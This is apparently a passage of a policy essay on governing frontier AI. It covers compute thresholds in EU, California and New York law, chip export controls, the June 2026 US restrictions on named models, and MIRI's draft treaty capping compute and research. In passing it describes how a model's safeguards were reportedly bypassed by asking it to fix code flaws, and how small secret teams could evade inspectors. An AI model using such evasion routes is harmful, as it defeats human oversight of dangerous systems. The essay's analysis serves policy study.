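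California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

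A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because a sudden takeoff could begin with a system that its developer never releases.

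California can fine these large developers up to $1 million per violation, but the fines don't apply to smaller ones. A start-up with no revenue could spend $170 million on a training run just over the threshold (again at DeepSeek's cost per FLOP) and would not have to report on the model's internal use.

New York's law uses the same threshold, the same revenue test and much of the same wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop or run a frontier model in the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026.

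| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans and safety tests | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish reports and a safety plan, report incidents | In force |
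| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Neither state law is secure. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a bill under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws altogether.

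### How better methods erode a threshold

Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to produce today, and the compute needed falls by a factor *r* every year. After *t* years it takes:

compute needed = 10²⁵ ÷ *r*^*t*

If *r* is 3, which is close to the usual estimate for language models, the compute required after three years is 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The cost falls from $17 million to about $600,000 even if chips get no cheaper. A developer could then produce the ability with a twenty-seventh of the compute that triggers the European duties.

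The result depends heavily on *r*. The table compares Gundlach's low estimate, the usual threefold figure and the low end of MIRI's range. The last column shows how long the team of ten would need on its own processors.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 3 years (FLOP) | Team's training time after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 77 years |
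| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | 12 years |
| 16 times | 6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²¹ | 4 weeks |

The threshold would remain a reasonable guide for several years at the slowest rate of progress, but would be almost useless within three years at the fastest. Nobody knows whether progress that fast can continue, and some of it may depend on smaller models learning from the answers of larger ones.

If new methods help more at larger scales, the compute that small developers need will fall more slowly. Suppose new methods cut the compute for the 10²⁵ ability by a factor of 27 in three years, but their advantage grows with scale as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. The compute for an ability that used to take 10²² FLOP would then fall only about fivefold, to 2 × 10²¹, or by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3. This is an extreme case, because most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues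 tested after the transformer helped about equally at every scale. Scale dependence also wouldn't stop a small developer from finding $600,000 to rent the compute for the larger run.

Regulators could respond by moving the threshold, but the direction depends on their aim. They would have to lower it every year to keep covering the same ability, or raise it to cover only the most advanced models. Epoch AI's compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4, released 28 months apart, imply that the training compute of such models grew about fourfold a year.

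Europe and California have both mainly chosen to keep their rules aimed at the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold to capture these models, which a handful of companies were then developing. California's technology department must recommend any changes to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that they still apply to models at the frontier. This approach spares small companies paperwork, and it makes sense if new dangers appear first in the largest models. But an ability that is dangerous in a frontier model remains dangerous once a start-up can afford to build it. According to the findings in California's law, models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need new legislation.

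### Which models cross the lines

DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the European threshold and Ripple about half. Both are general-purpose models under the Commission's guidelines, but neither would be subject to the duties for systemic risk unless the Commission designated it. The system Byrnes imagines would take about 3,000 times less compute than the threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
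|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | – | No | No |
| Ripple-65B Preview | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | – | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold and GPT-4 is above it, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on the index. A gain of that size corresponds to tasks roughly thirty times as long, according to the relationship that Epoch's researchers fitted between the index and METR's time horizon. Most models that are expensive to train are still above the threshold and most cheap ones are below it, but the threshold no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

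GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, is a problem for the state laws. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, the model used only two-thirds of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California. OpenAI would probably still count as a frontier developer because of other, larger models, but the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately, so it might not cover GPT-5. Companies can easily measure the compute they pay for, but outsiders can't easily check cases like this because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute.

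### Objections and replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. GPT-3's unexpected skill at arithmetic supports her point about prediction.

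Training thresholds also exclude the compute a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's agents may have used nearly as much compute on the Navier–Stokes problem as was used to train GPT-3, and none of it would count towards a training threshold. The threshold would apply equally to a company running one copy of a model and a company running 10,000 copies of it. Compute used for reinforcement learning does count, because it is part of training, and California's text explicitly includes it.

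Distillation from a larger model creates another gap, which New York's legislature tried to close. An early State Senate draft counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version the governor first signed limited this to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP, that would have exempted distilled models trained with less than about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final law has no distillation clause.

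Defenders of thresholds reply that compute should be only a first filter. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the case for compute governance with Sastry, made this argument with Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A threshold is easy to apply and identifies the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models can then determine what their developers must do. California's law already works partly this way, because large developers above the threshold must assess whether their models have capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

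Using compute as a first filter to decide which models to test addresses well the complaint that some very large models are harmless, since those models can pass the tests. It works less well for dangerous small models, because the filter can miss them and they then go untested. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if somebody notices them, and a small team working in secret may go unnoticed.

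### Chip export controls

The United States began using export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to slow China's military use of AI. The first rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but could do about as much arithmetic as the H100. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. The government restricted the H800 in October 2023.

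In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* discusses possibilities ranging from a stricter worldwide system to controls aimed only at places where smugglers operate. In the summer of 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and in December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200.

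China has far less compute than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. They also report that the amount of new capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it takes just over two years to grow sevenfold, so China has roughly the compute that the United States had two years ago. (These are shares of where chips ended up, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.)

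Chinese models are much less than two years behind. In May 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gap doesn't show how much effect the controls have had, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have probably held Chinese developers back somewhat at the frontier, where compute matters most, without preventing them from following closely. That would fit the finding by Mertens and colleagues that better methods can make up for a shortage of compute below the frontier.

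Export controls would do little to stop a small team. The diffusion rule let buyers in most countries import chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year without an ordinary licence. A team with that many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about ten weeks. Jenner & Block mention that the replacement rule could remove the exception for small orders, but this would not affect a team that rented its chips in the United States.

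### June 2026: restrictions on named models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that defines powerful models by their hacking ability rather than their training compute. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of that ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

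Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic shut off access for everyone to make sure it complied.

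The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, and officials had described only one narrow technique. It essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders can't judge who was right because the government hasn't published its evidence.

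The restrictions lasted just over two weeks. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the end of June. The company promised to give federal authorities early access to its frontier models and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of security bypasses.

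OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers.

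Conner's argument is persuasive as a description of how the largest companies now behave. A company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product has good reason to ask before releasing its own. The approach is also less predictable than a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate its training compute in advance but can't prepare for a secret test.

A test of ability has a clear advantage in dealing with small teams, because a model trained on ten processors could qualify as easily as one trained on 100,000. But the government has to know that the model exists. It knew about Mythos because Anthropic had announced the first version in April and was working with officials before the release of Fable 5. A team that wanted to avoid attention would not volunteer for the framework.

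The June restrictions also worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and could cut off its customers the same day. The Senate draft that Stan describes would give the government legal power to block unsafe models. That power would be most useful before release, because an order to the developer of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

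## Proposals to limit both computing hardware and research

European and American laws let developers train models of any size if they report on the risks. A compute cap goes further by forbidding anyone to use or own more than a fixed amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one as part of a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement that limits AI research as well as hardware.

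### What the draft agreement would allow

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and describe their numbers as guesses that experts should revise.

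| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Other training | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

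Under these rules, training DeepSeek-V3 or Ripple would have been illegal, and training GPT-3 would have needed approval. Training HRM-Text would not have needed approval, since Sapient used about 10²¹ FLOP on exactly 16 H100s. People could keep using existing models.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone running that many undeclared chips efficiently could break the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to break the upper limit of 10²⁴.

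Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would monitor these facilities with cameras and power measurements, and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's description. They could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

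A member country could ask for an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the coalition's council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

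*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes existing policies for assuming that hardware-level controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. Scher and colleagues largely acknowledge this problem. They expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years, so their plan starts with on-site inspectors.

### Why the agreement restricts research

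Better methods would let small clusters do what only large ones can do now. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall at the same rate. After three years the limit would be about 0.6 of an H100, and inspectors would have to monitor single processors. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

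Progress could also be much faster than that. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of up to 60 times a year. At that rate, the limit would fall below one processor within the first year. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Better algorithms and new paradigms are among the five because nobody can take back a method once it is widely known.

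The agreement would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips and better ways to make them. It would also restrict work on training a model across many small, scattered clusters, because such training would let people avoid the limit on cluster size. Officials would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Member countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

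The restrictions could extend to brain-inspired AI, including the method Byrnes expects. Scher and colleagues fear that banning only today's machine learning would encourage researchers to look for methods that the ban's definitions don't cover.

### How much compute do new methods take?

Limits on compute might slow research without any ban on ideas, because researchers need chips to test them. To examine this, Barnett (2025) listed 36 methods that developers used in the initial training of Llama 3 (a Meta model) and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

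The table groups all 36. The last column shows how long the team of ten would need to repeat the experiments behind one method, if its processors sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Methods | Examples | Time for the small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Ways to divide training among many processors | Short, but may need many more chips |
| Up to 10²¹ | 9 | The transformer; a common way to split text into tokens | Up to 12 days |
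| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | DeepSeek's way of keeping its experts equally busy | Up to 4 months |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | Llama 3's scaling law | Up to 3 years |
| Above 10²³ | 7 | The Chinchilla law; DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 3 to 12 years |

Barnett concludes that a cap at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these methods, and he doubts that caps alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's limits on training would have restricted even fewer methods. None of the 36 took more than 4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so none needed a training run above the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At least 24 needed no run large enough to require approval.

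A limit on hardware can allow more computation than a limit on total operations, because people can run their chips for as long as they like. Eight H100s at half speed would do about ten times as much computation in a month as a limit of, say, 10²¹ FLOP per researcher would allow. But a hardware limit can block methods that require many chips for a short time. One technique for sharing a model's memory among processors took almost no computation to test, but its inventors used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Most of the methods that a limit of eight H100s would have blocked are for training on large clusters, so people who obeyed the limit would have had little use for them.

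The finding that half of the methods would survive depends heavily on older work. The compute used for new methods grew about 2.5 times a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the hardware grew 2.1 times a year. Eight of the 36 methods date from 2024, and all eight took more than 10²¹ FLOP. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, though it would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

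However, researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the amount they spent per method roughly doubled each year. Under a cap, they could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner or run their chips for longer.

The figures are also too low because they omit failed experiments, the earlier research behind each method, and most of the later tests that showed whether it worked in large models. The study does not cover secret methods from companies such as OpenAI, or reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 methods, including nine that took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the estimate for eight H100s is less reliable than the one for total compute.

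### Finding a method and using it

The lack of later tests matters because the largest gains may appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Under a strict cap, a team could still have invented the transformer, but it could not have gained most of the benefit. The team might also have overlooked or misjudged other ideas, as Ricursive would have if it had tested Ripple's design only on its smallest models.

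A cap therefore does more to stop people from using new methods than from finding them. Scher (2026) adds in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a cap makes it easier to detect researchers who want to test an idea at scale. The draft agreement would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP, so anyone who brought an unfamiliar method to a monitored cluster would reveal that they had been doing forbidden research.

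This protection fails if the method works well on a few chips. Training the system Byrnes expects would take slightly more compute than the level that requires approval. But about ten H100s would be enough to train it, and nobody would have to declare a cluster that small. Barnett thinks a cap could even push researchers towards methods that need little compute, though he can't tell from his data how large the effect would be.

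### Watching researchers instead of chips

About half of the methods in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would therefore have to focus more on people. Scher describes 28 ways to check compliance, including interviews, searches and auditors inside companies. For secret projects, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

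The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Most of these people would probably obey the law, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative. Monitoring could still miss a small group with an unusual idea, because its members might never have worked at a leading company or attended a conference.

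These counts will become less useful as AI systems take over the research. A government can interview a few thousand scientists but not every copy of a model. Once AI can do the work, a secret project needs only the model and some chips. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems running on chips they know about.

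### Ordinary science, free speech and state power

Testing a new network on eight processors is normal work in a university department. A ban on publishing or teaching the result would reach much further into science than a rule about large data centres. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that limiting only research or only compute would not be enough, because either better methods or more compute can raise AI's abilities. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, with little effect outside AI.

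Limiting general AI research while exempting specific applications would be difficult, because researchers often don't know how general a discovery is. The transformer's inventors were working on translation, and AlexNet's inventors were working on recognising objects in photographs. An official who exempted specific applications might well have approved both projects. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, but concedes that it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to.

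Governments could also misuse the powers they would need to track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous for democracy, because a group of perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivalled power by building an obedient superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close but much weaker otherwise, since the surveillance would begin either way. Scher's later paper acknowledges that some of the checks could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. It calls for safeguards but leaves them to future work.

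Byrnes doubts that any of this will happen. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models that the idea would not be worth discussing even if it were good. He also worries that researchers looking for a replacement for language models can present themselves as allies of people who want to pause AI, because both groups criticise language models.

### How earlier restrictions held up

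The United States has restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule.

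Nuclear secrecy did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb four years after the United States. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty worked better, and people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea left and did the same. These controls worked as well as they did partly because a country that knows how to design a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium that is difficult to produce.

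Cryptography had no physical bottleneck like the uranium needed for nuclear weapons. The United States treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, and over the decades it placed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptographic patent applications. Strong encryption, including RSA, spread anyway. An AI method that works on a few processors would be about as hard to contain, but one that needs a large cluster would be easier to contain because governments could restrict chips as they do uranium.

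Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as those using genes for toxins, but they could continue most work in their field. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, AI researchers would give up much of their field's central work, so their cooperation would be harder to get. Money might help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs.

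### What happens to the chips during a pause

A long pause could create a hardware overhang. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, as new capacity has recently, it would be about a hundred times larger after five years. A country that left the agreement, or a developer that resumed work when it ended, could then make a much larger jump than was possible at the start of the pause.

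The agreement allows the coalition's council to limit yearly chip production for this reason, but doesn't require it to. The agreement's ban on designing better chips would also slow the growth. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against this because chips are useful for running existing models and they trust inspectors to notice a violation in time. A method like the one Byrnes expects would undermine that choice, since the chips already in use could run a huge number of copies of the AI.

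### Milder measures

Governments could delay the publication of important methods without banning the research. Scher suggests that leading developers submit results for review before publishing them and protect the methods they already keep secret. Outsiders would then depend on open research, which he thinks might be several months behind. That delay could give governments some time to prepare. Reviewing publications would not affect a team that never meant to publish, and such a team has the best chance of keeping a large lead.

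A duty to report discoveries would deal with that team more directly, provided the team obeyed the law. Barnett's *The Closing Window* recommends that governments require AI developers to report their systems' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and that they protect whistleblowers. The MIRI draft proposes a secure channel for people to report a restricted method they discover by accident. A government could set up such a channel, and require reports of any large gain in training efficiency, without adopting the bans.

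Officials could also test models for stronger abilities than their training compute would predict, which might reveal an unreported method. But they would get many false alarms, because efficiency varies widely even among one company's models.

Barnett also wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing time instead. The team of ten could still run its experiments, but on processors in a large data centre that officials could find.

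Society could instead prepare for powerful AI to become widely available. Faster distribution of security fixes, for example, would protect Firefox users from attacks like GLM-5.3's, no matter who built the model or how much compute it took. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. They also expect AI systems that can attack computer networks to arrive before all the important networks are secure, which is a reason to start on the fixes early.
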